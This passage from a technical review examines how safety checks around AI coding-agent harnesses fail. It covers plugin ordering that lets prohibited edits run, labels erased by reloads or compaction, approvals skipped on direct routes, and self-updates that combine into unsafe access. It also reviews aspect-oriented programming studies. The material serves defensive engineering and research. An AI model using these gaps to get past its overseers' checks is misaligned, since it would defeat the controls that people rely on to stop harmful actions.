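The alternatives also had disadvantages. When the researchers modified Permission Reviewer to examine requests that were already allowed, it evaluated all six later edits but asked the operator again about permitted ones. It also never received an edit that OpenCode's configuration had already denied. Another plugin, ACP, checks each call just before the tool runs, so the policy still applied to every edit. But when the policy referred an edit to the operator, the saved rule approved it automatically and the edit ran without a new prompt. The researchers had to modify ACP to restore that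 prompt.

Claude Code handled a similar case well. After the researchers saved a rule allowing shell commands, a hook from the plugin Hookify still checked both test commands and blocked a destructive deletion.

### Labels that a reload erases

Airlock, a plugin for DeepSeek Harness, puts a trusted or untrusted label on each source the model reads. Xia and colleagues gave it a rule that denies edits while an untrusted source is influencing the model. They then changed only where Airlock stores its log. The harness reloaded the plugin, and the new copy had none of the old labels, so it allowed an edit even though the untrusted text was still in the model's prompt.

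A second plugin, RiskProof, lost its labels when the researchers switched it from observe to enforce mode. A comment in its code describes this behavior. The loss violates the researchers' chosen requirement that labels carry over from observe mode, but a company without that requirement would not count it as a failure.

Airlock could also lose track of an untrusted source when the harness compacted the conversation, replacing the older part with a summary and keeping the recent part word for word. Airlock denied the edit if the source was in the older part, because the summary inherited its label, but allowed the edit if the source was in the recent part. The harness had renamed the fields that describe which part of the history a summary replaces, and Airlock still looked for the old names.

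The researchers tried two repairs. The first updated Airlock to use the new field names, and the second rebuilt the labels from the harness's stored history before every decision. Both worked after compaction, but only the second worked after a plugin reload, because the first still kept its labels in memory.

Rebuilding caused 41 of Airlock's 390 tests to fail because the simulated harness in those tests lacked the function that the repair used to read the history. Two other designs that kept labels outside the running plugin also survived both operations. A version that stored nothing and refused any summary of unknown origin prevented all eight restricted edits but also refused all four harmless ones.

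### Approvals that only one route respects

Deep Agents, a harness from the makers of LangChain, can ask an operator to review all the tool calls in a model's response at once. This batched review records each rejection as a message. The harness's router reads the message and withholds the rejected call, but LangChain middleware can send calls to the tools without going through the router.

Xia and colleagues tested batched review against review of each call at the moment it runs. They tried both on the normal route and on two direct routes, with an operator who approved, rejected or did not answer. Review of each call worked in all nine cases. Batched review worked on the normal route but failed in four of the six cases on the direct routes. In three of those failures the call ran before anyone had asked the operator, and in the fourth it ran after the operator had rejected it.

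Pausing an agent for approval can cause a related problem. Deep Agents normally saves the result of each tool call, so a paused agent can resume without repeating finished work. When the researchers grouped a finished edit with one awaiting approval, the agent repeated the finished edit on resuming. If approval had been given, the duplicate stopped the program from compiling. LangChain's documentation warns against such grouping.

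A plugin for OpenCode lets several agents share a message board. While the plugin kept running, an agent that had shut down could still receive new messages, because the plugin looked it up in a list that never expired. After a restart, the plugin checked the agent's stored status instead and refused new messages, even though the stored record was the same in both cases.

### Five questions about a check

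From these cases, Xia and colleagues derived five questions for anyone who combines checks:

| | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Does each relevant call reach the check before the action happens? | Tool Approval answered before Governance could run |
| Eligibility | Does the check act on every kind of request that the rule covers? | Permission Reviewer ignored edits that a saved rule allowed |
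| Lifetime | Does the stored information last as long as the decision needs it? | A reload erased Airlock's labels |
| Interpretation | Do the programs that write and read this information agree on its format and meaning? | Airlock looked for field names that the harness had changed |
| Control | Who can change the order or the stored information, and does that party depend on it? | DeepSeek Harness moved Governance to the end of the chain |

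Reachability is the requirement of complete mediation applied to a series of checks. The question about control is the most useful addition for checks attached from outside, because the people who attach them usually don't decide when the harness reloads plugins or how it stores the conversation. Even a well-written plugin can depend on a detail that the harness's developers feel free to change.

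The researchers did not estimate how common these failures are. They chose the cases to show different ways of combining checks, and the evidence on callback order comes mainly from one pair of plugins in one harness, with a few substitutes. The DeepSeek Harness versions were developer previews, and their loading behaviour may well change. Programs stood in for the operator in every test and for the model in most, so the study doesn't show how a real operator would react to the prohibited edit. Nearly all the operations took place while no edit was in progress. But the mechanisms are clear enough that anyone running these versions can test for the same failures.

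### Would a declared order or a veto solve the problem?

A harness developer might reply that these are ordinary mistakes with standard solutions. The harness could let plugins declare their order, as AspectJ does, or it could run every check and block the action if any of them refuses it. Security engineers call the second approach deny-overrides, and Kubernetes uses it to combine the outside checks that validate changes to a system.

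A declared order would have prevented the failure with Governance, and Xia and colleagues recommend that harness designers provide one. Registering Governance first also prevented the failure in their tests. They didn't test what happens when two plugins are both set to run first. AspectJ's compiler can reject contradictory declarations before the program runs, but a harness that loads plugins during use would need to look for contradictions at each load and have a rule for what to do with an agent that is already running.

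Several of the other failures also don't depend on order. Permission Reviewer would have ignored the edit wherever it came in the sequence, and Airlock ran at the right time but its labels were missing. Batched review can prompt for an answer before the tool runs and still fail, because the direct route doesn't check that answer. If an operator can edit an action, no single position is right for the policy rule.

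Deny-overrides is the better solution for checks that only allow or refuse. If every check runs, the final decision is the same in any order, and one check cannot cancel another's refusal. With this method, Tool Approval's "allow" would not have ended the chain. However, if the harness prompts the operator before it has collected the other checks' results, the operator wastes time on actions that a rule is about to refuse.

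But deny-overrides works only if some check issues a refusal. A check can evaluate only the actions that pass through its position (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026, *guardscope*), so deny-overrides cannot stop an action that bypasses the check. It also does not help when a check abstains, as Permission Reviewer did. A stricter harness could require an explicit "allow" from every check on a list and treat silence as a refusal, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. That would have stopped the prohibited edits in both DeepSeek Harness and OpenCode.

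Even this version would not have helped with Airlock, which would have returned "allow" after the reload because it had no record of the untrusted source. The harness would need to detect that the labels were missing, or keep them somewhere a reload doesn't erase.

Deny-overrides also does not settle what happens when a check returns "ask the operator" instead of "allow" or "refuse". In the test of ACP, a saved approval counted as the operator's answer, and the edit went ahead. The company has to decide whether a standing approval is enough, and it may decide differently for fixing a typing error than for changing a password file. A check that rewrites an action causes another problem, because the other checks may have approved the earlier version.

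Companies can test combinations of checks even if they cannot prove that the checks are independent. The earlier test with an invented customer record would detect many of these failures if the company also ran it after each settings change, plugin reload and saved approval. For the customer-data rule, the test should include an operator who approves, because a refusal would hide that the rule never ran. It should also cover sequences of operations, because one repair to Airlock failed only when a reload followed compaction.

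## How aspect-oriented programs fared under maintenance

From the late 1990s on, researchers tried to measure how often lost matches and conflicting advice do damage, and whether aspects save enough work elsewhere to make up for it. Some converted existing programs to aspects and recorded the difficulties. Others made the same changes to versions of a program with and without aspects, and counted the edits or timed the programmers.

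Maintenance studies of aspect-oriented programs have conflicting results, partly because they examined different kinds of concern. A concern is homogeneous if the same code has to run in many places, such as a log entry before every tool call. It is heterogeneous if each place needs its own code. One pointcut with one piece of advice can replace a hundred copies of a log entry, but a heterogeneous concern that affects a hundred places still needs a hundred pieces of advice.

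### Berkeley DB and its 38 features

Berkeley DB is a database engine that programmers build into other software. Kästner, Apel and Batory moved 38 features of its Java edition, which had about 84,000 lines of code, into aspects so that users could leave out the ones they did not need (*A Case Study Implementing Features Using AspectJ*, 2007). The features included caches, usage statistics, debugging logs and the locks that stop simultaneous operations from interfering with each other. The code became harder to read and maintain as the aspects multiplied, although the team had expected good results. They stopped after converting about a tenth of the program because the work had become repetitive and they expected to learn nothing more.

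Most of the aspects did not need AspectJ's special features. Of 482 pieces of advice, fewer than 11% applied in more than one place, and only seven used a name pattern to select several join points. The team rarely used conditional pointcuts, such as those that select a call only while another function is running. Of all the extensions, 57% added functions, fields or classes to the base program, which requires no pointcut.

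A pointcut that applies in only one place has the drawbacks of an aspect but saves no repetition. In one example, the AspectJ code for logging each deletion was about twice as long as an ordinary Java extension and had to repeat the function's parameters five times. The locking feature alone had 104 pieces of advice. The team found features of that size impossible to understand without tools that show where advice applies, and the available tool showed this only when the whole program compiled.

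The team also had to change the base program. AspectJ has no join point for a statement in the middle of a function, so the team inserted 164 empty functions to give aspects somewhere to attach. Some of these also passed along local variables that advice could not otherwise read. AspectJ also limits any check that refuses an action by raising an error. In Java, a function has to declare most of the errors it may raise, and advice cannot add to that list. The team had to either use errors that need no declaration, which callers can easily forget to handle, or declare the aspects' errors in the base program.

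The team converted features one at a time, and each conversion changed code that earlier aspects relied on, so the logging and locking aspects broke often. Some pointcuts selected the wrong places, which the team noticed only when they rechecked every feature. The compiler warned them only when advice no longer applied anywhere, so it would not warn them if a safety check that covers many places stopped covering some of them.

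Berkeley DB was a hard case for aspects, however. *Aspect-Oriented Refactoring of Berkeley DB* (Kästner 2007), the thesis behind the study, explained that the project dealt with features rather than the small, homogeneous concerns that most earlier work had chosen. Kästner picked an existing, well-designed program so that nobody could shape it to suit aspects. The team accepted that some of the trouble comes from pulling features out of any program that was not built for it, and thought AspectJ might still work where designers had planned for extension. They also judged readability themselves, without timing anyone making a change or asking outside programmers to read the two versions.

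Two other studies suggest that the result was not peculiar to this team. In *Measuring the Effects of Aspect-Oriented Refactoring on Component Relationships*, Yokomori, Siy and colleagues studied the converted Berkeley DB and a drawing program, JHotDraw. They counted how many modules used one another and how many contained similar code. The base programs became simpler, but the results were mixed when the aspects were included. In one release of the converted JHotDraw, most of the duplicated code had moved into the aspects, and only six pairs of similar modules had been eliminated. In *How AspectJ is Used*, Apel and Batory (2008) examined eleven AspectJ programs by different programmers. On average, 86% of the code was ordinary object-oriented code, 12% used AspectJ's basic mechanisms, and only 2% used advanced ones, such as advice that applies in several places.

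### Four concerns in an operating system

The best result for aspects comes from FreeBSD, an operating system that grew from about 212,000 lines in version 2 to 474,000 in version 4. In *Back to the Future*, Coady and Kiczales (2002) rewrote four concerns in version 2 as aspects, using an aspect language for C modelled on AspectJ. They then carried the aspects over to versions 3 and 4 and compared the edits this required with those in the original code.

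One aspect reported when a process might wait forever for a device such as a disk. Its pointcut selected every call to `tsleep`, the function that makes a process wait, from the folder that holds most of the code for devices:

| FreeBSD version | Calls to `tsleep` in the folder | Edits to the aspect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | |
| 3 | 55 | none |
| 4 | 110 | none |

Independent developers wrote these device drivers, and none of them had to do anything for the aspect to cover their code.

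Another aspect enforced disk quotas, which limit how much storage each user can take up. Of the four aspects, it is the closest to a spending limit on an agent. The original quota code was in 29 places in version 2 and 46 in version 4, and two file systems contained nearly identical copies that had begun to differ, though so far only in style. The aspect replaced the copies with one shared version. But its pointcuts listed file system functions by name, so Coady and Kiczales had to add pointcuts and advice when later versions introduced new operations that consumed storage. The first aspect needed no such updates because FreeBSD's drivers all wait by calling one function. The file systems had many ways to use up a disk, and a rule about data leaving a company would face a similar problem because data can leave in many ways.

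Aspects also helped with the code that determines when to free memory. The conditions differed from place to place, and FreeBSD's programmers had tidied some but missed others, probably because the code was so spread out. The aspect put all the conditions next to each other.

The study has serious limits, most of which Coady and Kiczales stated. A single developer updated four concerns in isolation and never produced a complete release. Versions 3 and 4 existed before the aspects did, so Coady and Kiczales may have chosen pointcuts that suited changes they could look up. They also had to restructure some of FreeBSD's functions before they could apply the aspects. *Improving evolvability of operating systems with AspectC* (2003), a thesis from the same university, extends the favourable conclusion to more concerns, systems and versions, but this broader conclusion is inferred from case studies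 of FreeBSD.

### Nine changes to Health Watcher

Health Watcher is a web system that citizens use to register complaints about health issues. *On the Impact of Aspectual Decompositions on Design Stability* (Greenwood, Bartolomei and colleagues, 2007) compared a version in Java with versions in AspectJ and CaesarJ, another aspect-oriented language. Each began at about 4,000 lines. The aspects handled database storage, communication between machines, and simultaneous use. The researchers then made the same nine changes to every version, which gave them ten releases of each.

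Adding up their figures for lines added and lines changed gives these totals:

| Change | Java | AspectJ |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent updates to complaints that are closed | 112 | 84 |
| Separate the code for communication between machines | 334 | 0 |
| Let users search more types of data | 666 | 299 |
| Separate error handling and improve recovery | 286 | 201 |
| The other five changes | 327 | 132 |
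| All nine | 1,725 | 716 |

By the last release, the researchers had added or changed 32% of the lines in the Java version and 18–19% in the aspect-oriented versions. They also found that the code for storage, communication and simultaneous use stayed better separated from the rest of the program in the aspect-oriented versions.

This is good evidence that aspects can reduce edits to existing code, but the totals somewhat overstate their advantage. Two of the nine changes account for about 70% of the difference between Java and AspectJ. One of these changes separated the communication code in the Java version, while the AspectJ version needed no edits because its aspects had separated that code from the start. The counts also seem to leave out code inside newly created modules, since one change gave the AspectJ version 29 new modules but only four added lines. This would favour aspects, because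 they put new behaviour in new modules.

The rule about closed complaints most resembles a safety check because it refuses an action. Greenwood and colleagues judged the Java version clearly better for this change, even though it took more lines of code. The aspect-oriented version needed extra functions in the base program for the aspects to attach to, 12 new pointcuts, and 16 new modules, compared with 12 in Java. Aspects did not improve error handling either, again because programmers had to create artificial functions to pass information to them.

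The researchers also found that edits to the AspectJ and CaesarJ versions spread to modules that seemed unrelated. Two of the nine changes invalidated pointcuts elsewhere in the program. The totals in the table describe the code after these faults were fixed, because the researchers ran the same tests on all three versions of every release and had any differences corrected. The totals include the lines needed for a repair, but not how long a pointcut was wrong or what the program did in the meantime.

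### What caused the faults

Ferrari, Burrows and colleagues (2010), in *An exploratory study of fault-proneness in evolving aspect-oriented programs*, analysed faults collected from three aspect-oriented systems in different fields as the systems changed. They attributed 40% of the reported faults to a lack of awareness between base code and aspects, which is the risk that obliviousness brings. They also found that AspectJ's main mechanisms (pointcuts, advice and the declarations that add fields or functions to classes) were about equally prone to faults, although many programmers believed that pointcuts caused most of the trouble. If the mechanisms are equally fault-prone in general, a better pointcut language would prevent only some of these faults.

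The 40% is a share of the faults, not a rate, so we can't tell from it whether the same three systems would have had more faults without aspects. They might have, since programmers also forget to add scattered code. The sample probably contains too few of the faults that matter most for safety, because lost matches rarely lead to complaints.

Counting edits is a poor substitute for this kind of study. *Reasoning about Faults in Aspect-Oriented Programs* reports that programmers repeatedly introduce the same kinds of fault when they maintain aspects, and that popular measures do not reliably detect some of these faults. The measures included how strongly modules depend on one another and how much of the code changes. A version of Health Watcher could score well on both and still contain a check that no longer runs.

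### How long programmers took

Endrikat and Hanenberg (2011), in *Is Aspect-Oriented Programming a Rewarding Investment into Future Code Changes?*, treated writing aspects as an up-front effort that is worthwhile only if later changes take less time. In 2013 they published an experiment in which 15 students wrote code for a small library program with 26 classes, using both Java and AspectJ, and then changed that code. The students took significantly longer with AspectJ on five of nine tasks, and the other four showed no significant difference.

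Hanenberg and colleagues found something similar in 2009, when 20 students added concerns to a small game. The students were faster with Java overall, but faster with AspectJ for logging and for checks that reject missing values. Both concerns are homogeneous, and the second is a simple check on a call's arguments. A difficulty with such experiments is that each student solves the same task twice, and the second attempt benefits from the first.

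Przybylek argued that quantification and obliviousness make programs harder to understand and maintain, and later tested this in experiments where nobody did the same task in both AspectJ and Java. The program simulated telephone calls, timed them and charged for them. In the first experiment, 35 students had to work out how it behaved. Those who read the AspectJ version took 63 minutes on average, compared with 49 minutes for those who read the Java version.

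In the second experiment, 24 students extended the program they already knew. Przybylek counted their changes in small units, such as adding a function or editing the body of one. The Java group needed more than twice as many changes as the AspectJ group but finished slightly sooner, in 84 minutes rather than 93.

Both versions came from a sample program that AspectJ's makers wrote to demonstrate the language, which may have favored the AspectJ version. The instructions may have favored it too, because students had to extend the program without altering existing code where possible, which is easier with aspects than with Java. The longer reading times for the AspectJ version are more persuasive because the sample was meant to promote AspectJ.

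The students in these experiments knew Java much better than AspectJ, so some of the extra time may have been due to the unfamiliar language. Evidence from industry is scarcer. Mortensen and colleagues (2012) converted three in-house programs for designing computer chips and followed them through several revisions. The versions with aspects needed 5.8%, 4.9% and 2.3% fewer changed lines, with the smallest reduction in the largest program. These reductions were much smaller than in Health Watcher.

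### Changing access control in a screening clinic

One experiment dealt with concerns very close to safety checks. Hovsepyan, Scandariato and colleagues, in *Preserving Aspects via Automation*, used a system for managing breast-cancer screening images. It controlled who could see patient data and monitored whether its services responded quickly enough. Seventeen postgraduate researchers made four changes, nine of them in a Java version and eight in an AspectJ version, each about 2,100 lines long. These were the average times in minutes:

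| Change | Java | AspectJ |
|---|---|---|
| Create a diagnosis record automatically, without an access check on the internal call | 17.1 | 11.8 |
| Add image processing and measure its response time | 10.8 | 20.7 |
| Limit how often radiographers may open patient data | 17.3 | 7.7 |
| Record the processor's load | 6.0 | 3.8 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The limit on opening patient data counts as a safety check here because the system had to log each access and refuse further ones above a threshold. The AspectJ group added it in less than half the time the Java group took. Java participants were unsure of their solutions because they had to duplicate so much code.

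In the image-processing change, by contrast, the response time had to exclude certain steps inside a function, and AspectJ had no simple way to express that. Most of the AspectJ group removed the aspect and put its code back into the ordinary program. This is reasonable for a measuring task. If a maintainer did the same to a safety check, the check might keep working at first, but the people responsible for the policy would no longer have it in one place.

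The timings also did not reflect a difference in quality. For the automatic record, participants had to let the system's own calls skip the access check. In AspectJ, a programmer can state this condition directly by excluding calls made while another service is running. Many in the Java group instead assumed that a call with no user was internal, which introduced a security threat. Their solutions had passed the automated tests. The researchers gave no exact number and did not describe a security review of both groups' code, so the groups' rates of such errors can't be compared. The result does show that a change to access control can pass its tests and still be unsafe, with or without aspects.

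The experiment had only 17 participants, 15 of them from the researchers' own laboratory. A supervisor did part of each task by updating the design models from which software generated the code. Still, the participants were more experienced than most students, and the AspectJ group rated themselves competent or expert in the language. That may explain why they did so much better than Hanenberg's students, though the tasks also differed.

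### Why the results differ

The kind of concern best explains why the results disagree. Aspects did best at tracing calls to `tsleep`, rejecting missing values and limiting access to patient data, all of which required running much the same code in many places. They did worst in Berkeley DB, where nearly every place needed different code, and in the tasks that required details from inside a function.

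Whether the aspects were there from the start also mattered. Health Watcher's AspectJ version had separated its main concerns before the first of the nine changes, so the study measured the benefit of that separation but not the work of achieving it. The Berkeley DB study mainly measured that work. A company adding a check to a finished agent has to do the initial work and then maintain the result, although it usually has only one concern to attach, compared with 38 in the Berkeley DB study.

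Measures of structure and measures of time can give conflicting results for the same code, as in Przybylek's second experiment. An aspect may reduce a change from ten edits to one, but the programmer has to find out what that edit will affect, which takes minutes in a program of a few thousand lines. Aspects should help most in programs so large that finding all ten places is the hard part, but nobody ran a controlled comparison on a program of that size.

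The evidence also comes from a small group of programs. *An Exploratory Study of the Design Impact of Language Features*, for example, compared ways of agreeing on an interface between aspects and base code on many releases of Health Watcher and of MobileMedia, a phone application for photos, music and video. Studying more releases of the same program adds data but cannot show whether the program's original design happened to suit aspects.

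The record is moderately favourable for checks that apply one test to many tools. `CustomerDataRule` would be such a check if every tool passed outgoing text in the same form. If its author had to write separate advice to read the recipient from an email, the audience from a web post and the destination from a shell command, the rule would be more like a Berkeley DB feature. The company would then still have its policy in one file, but should not expect to spend less time maintaining it.

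### The cost of a missed join point

None of these researchers measured how much harm results when a check stops covering an action. They counted edits, minutes and faults, so a pointcut that misses a log entry scores as badly as one that misses a leak.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the time that an aspect saves per change and L the loss when a gap in a check lets something harmful through. Let p be the probability that a change leads to such a loss. Aspects are then worthwhile if

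```
s > ( p_aspect − p_scattered ) × L
```

Suppose an aspect saves ten minutes per change, roughly what it saved for the limit on patient data, and a leak loses the company 1,000 hours of work. On average, the aspect then loses more time than it saves if it raises the probability of a leak by more than 1 in 6,000 per change. Hovsepyan and colleagues observed 68 completed tasks in total, far too few to detect a difference of that size. Aspects could also reduce leaks as well as save time, because programmers who scatter tests by hand forget some of them. No study establishes whether aspects make leaks more or less likely.

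Experiments with volunteers are also a poor test of what happens when a developer doesn't know about an aspect. Participants who worked on an AspectJ version knew that it contained aspects, and some had just had a lesson on them. The developer who renames `send_email` may never have heard of the customer-data rule. Only the fault reports that Ferrari and colleagues collected are relevant to that situation, and they include only faults that someone noticed.

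Ordinary tests would not fill the gap. Van Deursen, Marin and Moonen pointed out in *A Systematic Aspect-Oriented Refactoring and Testing Strategy, and its Application to JHotDraw* that programmers can reuse a base program's tests after adding a logging aspect, because the program's functions should behave as before. An aspect that adds security checks can make a function fail in new ways, and the resulting faults may appear wherever that function is called, so existing tests are much less useful. Existing tests also would not reveal a lost match.

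To measure how often edits to the base program make a check fail, researchers would need to let programmers who don't know about the check edit the program for months, and attempt a forbidden action after every edit. They would also need a second group to edit a version with the same check scattered through its code, and enough edits in both versions to observe rare failures.

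## How agent harnesses change and what happens to their checks

Agent harnesses would suit such an experiment because they change so fast. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted the releases of five open-source coding harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18 a week, so a rule attached to it from outside has to keep working through two or three new versions a day. Codex averaged 12.4 a week, and the slowest, OpenHands CLI, averaged 1.5. Over the same period, Microsoft's code editor VS Code averaged 0.8 and GitHub's command-line tool 0.6.

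Much of the work on agents goes into this layer. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 26,174 of about 57,780 development records (such as bug reports and code changes) from 30 open-source agents concerned the harness. Neither study attempted a forbidden action after each release, so the evidence on safety checks is less direct. It comes from locating the checks in successive versions and from combining changes that had each passed a test.

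### ZeroClaw over four versions

Yu examined ZeroClaw at four points between 16 and 23 February 2026, a week in which it grew from 91 source files to 200. For each concern, Yu searched the code for typical words and function names, and calculated the share of files that contained them:

| Concern | 16 Feb (91 files) | 18 Feb (161 files) | 21 Feb (192 files) | 23 Feb (200 files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
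| Error handling | 79% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Configuration | 50% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Security | 51% | 42% | 50% | 52% |
| Logging | 37% | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Path validation | 31% | 29% | 34% | 34% |
| Retries after failure | 30% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Rate limiting | 15% | 16% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the shares barely changed while the number of files more than doubled, so the scattered code grew with the program. The number of files with security code rose from about 46 to 104 over the week. A central module doesn't remove the copies that programmers have already written elsewhere. Between the last two versions, the developers enlarged ZeroClaw's dedicated security module from 11 files to 16, but the share of files with security code still rose slightly.

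The copies also report refusals differently. The fourth version limits the rate of actions separately in three places: the security policy, the gateway that receives outside requests, and checks written directly into the tools. When a limit is reached, the shell tool returns a result marked as unsuccessful, the gateway returns an error, and the scheduler returns "false" with a message. Any code that explains refusals to the model has to recognise all of these. If it misses one, the model may treat the refusal as an ordinary fault and keep retrying.

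The code for human approval is even more scattered. ZeroClaw has an `approval` module, but it contains only one of the 17 files that handle approval. Six of the others are in the tools, two in the security module and two in the code for messaging channels.

Yu's counts are upper bounds. In the samples of matching files that Yu read, 80% of the matches for security were genuine, compared with 64% for rate limiting and 32% for path validation. The path validation search looked for a function that tests how a piece of text begins, which programmers also use on web addresses. The corrected estimates are about 83 files for security, 19 for rate limiting and 22 for path validation. A word search also can't distinguish a file that calls a central check from one that contains its own version. The three forms of rate limiting are better evidence of a problem, because Yu found them by reading the code.

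The stability of the shares is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only seven days. ZeroClaw's developers added 109 files in that time, but they probably didn't have long enough to notice the duplication and clean it up.

### Eight annotations in place of 195 lines

The eight functions in Yu's trial of annotations were six tools, the gateway and the scheduler. Yu reconstructed their rate-limiting code in a separate program and replaced it with one ready-made aspect. Two of the annotations look like this:

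```
#[aspect(RateLimitAspect::new(100, 3600s))]
fn execute_shell(cmd: &str) -> Result<...> { .. }

#[aspect(RateLimitAspect::new(10, 60s))]
fn handle_gateway(key: &str) -> Result<...> { .. }
```

The numbers are the call limit and the period in seconds. The drop from about 195 lines to eight doesn't count the aspect, which came from a library. Three error formats became one, as did two counting methods. The program compiled and passed its tests.

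This is a proof of concept, and nobody ran the new version inside ZeroClaw. Yu estimated from it that aspects for all seven concerns in the table would remove 2,100 to 2,700 lines. That estimate is probably too high, because a rate limit is the same everywhere, while code that recovers from an error usually depends on what failed. Such differences removed most of the benefit of aspects in Berkeley DB.

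Merging the copies can also change what a rule means. If each annotation keeps its own count, six tools with a limit of 100 actions an hour each allow 600 in total. A company that wants one limit for the whole agent has to set up a shared counter, which Yu's pattern also permits.

If ZeroClaw's developers forget to annotate a new function, it still has no limit. At the project's pace of growth, they would have many chances to forget, so they would also need a test that checks every tool.

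### Tools that disappear and rules that move

Moving a check into one place helps only if the actions it refers to stay recognisable. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and compared April and July 2026 versions of eight of them. In those three months, Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million, and Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral, grew by 77%.

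Some tools that a check might have named no longer exist. Mistral Vibe's developers swapped its search-and-replace tool for a different editing tool. Google removed `save_memory` from Gemini CLI, and the model now saves memories by editing files with its ordinary editing tools. A company that wanted to review an agent's memories could have attached a check to `save_memory`. After the update, that check would match nothing, and a new one would have to distinguish memory files from the other files the agent edits.

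Tool names can change even without a new release. OpenCode gives OpenAI's GPT models a tool called `apply_patch` instead of the `edit` and `write` tools it gives other models. A check that matches only `edit` and `write` stops running when an employee selects a GPT model in the settings.

Rules that exist only in the prompt are no safer. OpenAI dropped the rule against committing code (saving a set of changes to a project's history) from Codex's newest prompts and relied on settings instead. Mistral deleted a "Never Commit" rule from its prompt. A setting that the harness enforces is better than a sentence that the model may ignore, but a company that had counted on the old sentence would have lost it in a routine update.

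Barbaste and colleagues recommend keeping safety rules in data or policy files, separate from the harness's ordinary code, because such files survive when developers rewrite that code. Codex's rules for shell commands work this way, and can include their own test cases:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern   = ["git", "status"],
    decision  = "allow",
    match     = [["git", "status", "--short"]],
    not_match = [["git", "push"]],
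)
```

The rule allows a command that reports the state of a project. When Codex loads the file, it tests that the pattern matches the first example and not the second. This catches a badly written pattern but not a change elsewhere in the system. If someone adds a tool that uploads code without the shell, no shell rule applies to it, even though every example still passes and the policy file's text is intact. The text of `CustomerDataRule` was likewise intact after `send_email` was renamed.

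The study by Barbaste and colleagues is limited because they read the code without running the agents, and for Claude Code they had only a copy of the source that had been circulating since March. In July they had to substantially revise three of their April findings. In their experience, lists of tools and features went out of date within weeks, while the overall structure of a harness lasted. That is a reason to attach a check to a stage that every tool call goes through and to avoid lists of tool names where possible.

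### Changes that pass every test

A change that keeps every name the same can still affect a check by altering what the agent does. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 50 bug-fixing tasks. They used the same model throughout and ran every task twice. The agent fixed 30.5% of the bugs on average, with no significant trend across the releases. But its token use (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes) rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest.

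Some of the increase came in jumps. Version 0.1.5, released a day after version 0.1.4, raised token use by 52% and the average number of tool calls from 7.3 to 10.6. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the model receives tool output. Version 0.3.0 more than doubled token use, from 259,000 per task to about 600,000. Every change in both releases had passed the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code worked, not how the agent behaved.

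Suppose a company had capped each task at 400,000 tokens. Before version 0.3.0, the average task would have finished well below the cap. Afterwards, the cap would have stopped it partway, even though nobody had changed the cap or the model.

A new harness could also lead the agent to take routes that an incomplete check doesn't cover, just as a new model can. But Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured cost and success, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the extra tool calls would have bypassed a check. They also used a fairly small model, and a more capable one might react less to changes in the harness.

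### Harnesses that update themselves

A developer made each change in these cases, but some harnesses now modify themselves. After a task, software uses the record of what happened to store a memory, rewrite part of the prompt, save a reusable procedure (called a skill) or build a new tool. The obvious safeguard is to test each update before the harness keeps it.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether updates that are safe by themselves can be unsafe together. In its introductory example, a prompt update adds Bob to the group `authorize_group`, and a memory update adds the account BoA to the list `bank_account`. A standing rule gives everyone in the group access to every account on the list, so the two updates together give Bob access to BoA.

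| Updates in place | Is Bob in the group? | Is BoA on the list? | Can Bob reach BoA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | no | no |
| prompt only | yes | no | no |
| memory only | no | yes | no |
| both | yes | yes | yes |

The rule works as written in all four rows. The two updates changed what two of its terms refer to, and they cause a problem only together.

The customer-data rule could fail in the same way. Suppose `Staff.isOutsider` treats the group address "accounts" as internal. One update adds an outside bookkeeper to that group so that the bookkeeper receives payment reminders. Another makes the agent list the largest customers in its monthly email to the group. Neither update alone sends customer data outside the company. With both, the bookkeeper receives the customer list, and the rule allows the email because the recipient is still "accounts".

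Zhang and colleagues tested for such failures by running each request in the four configurations in the table, with everything else held constant. They kept a case only if the agent was safe without either update, and was safe and still did its job with each update alone. They counted it as a failure if the agent did something unsafe with both updates and the record of its actions linked this to the combination. The updates came from existing self-improvement methods, not from attackers.

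They repeated the test with three updates at a time, which takes eight configurations. They counted a failure only if all seven configurations with fewer updates were safe.

| Test set | Unsafe with two updates | Unsafe only with all three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | too few cases to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

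That makes 43 failures with two updates and 18 with three. A company that tested every pair of updates would have missed all 18.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in practice. The AgentDojo cases came from 60 versions of a single request to calculate a refund, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures are closely related. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B, which is now old.

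Chance may also explain some of the failures. Suppose an agent misbehaved at random in 1.5% of its runs, whatever updates it had. The filter would keep the cases in which the first three runs happened to be safe, and the fourth would still go wrong 1.5% of the time, which is the rate on Agent Security Bench. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agent's actions to rule this out, but they don't report repeating the runs. A control group in which the fourth run also had no updates would have been more convincing. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a rate of 14%, and the example of Bob doesn't depend on the statistics.

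### Too many combinations to test

A company could try to test every combination whenever the harness changes. Zhang and colleagues divided the parts of a harness into three types: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. If each type has n items, and a combination takes at most one item from each of at least two types, the number of combinations is

```
3n² + n³
```

The first term counts the pairs and the second counts the triples. With 10 items of each type there are 1,300 combinations, and with 20 there are 9,200. Adding one item creates (1 + n)² − 1 more, which is 120 when n is 10 and 440 when n is 20. These counts are too low, because an agent can use several memories at once. If any selection from 30 items could matter, there would be over a billion combinations.

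Passing a test with both updates installed also doesn't show that they work together, because the test may not include a request that uses both. In that case, they first run together when a user's request needs both.

Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a monitor that waits for combinations to occur. It works in four steps:

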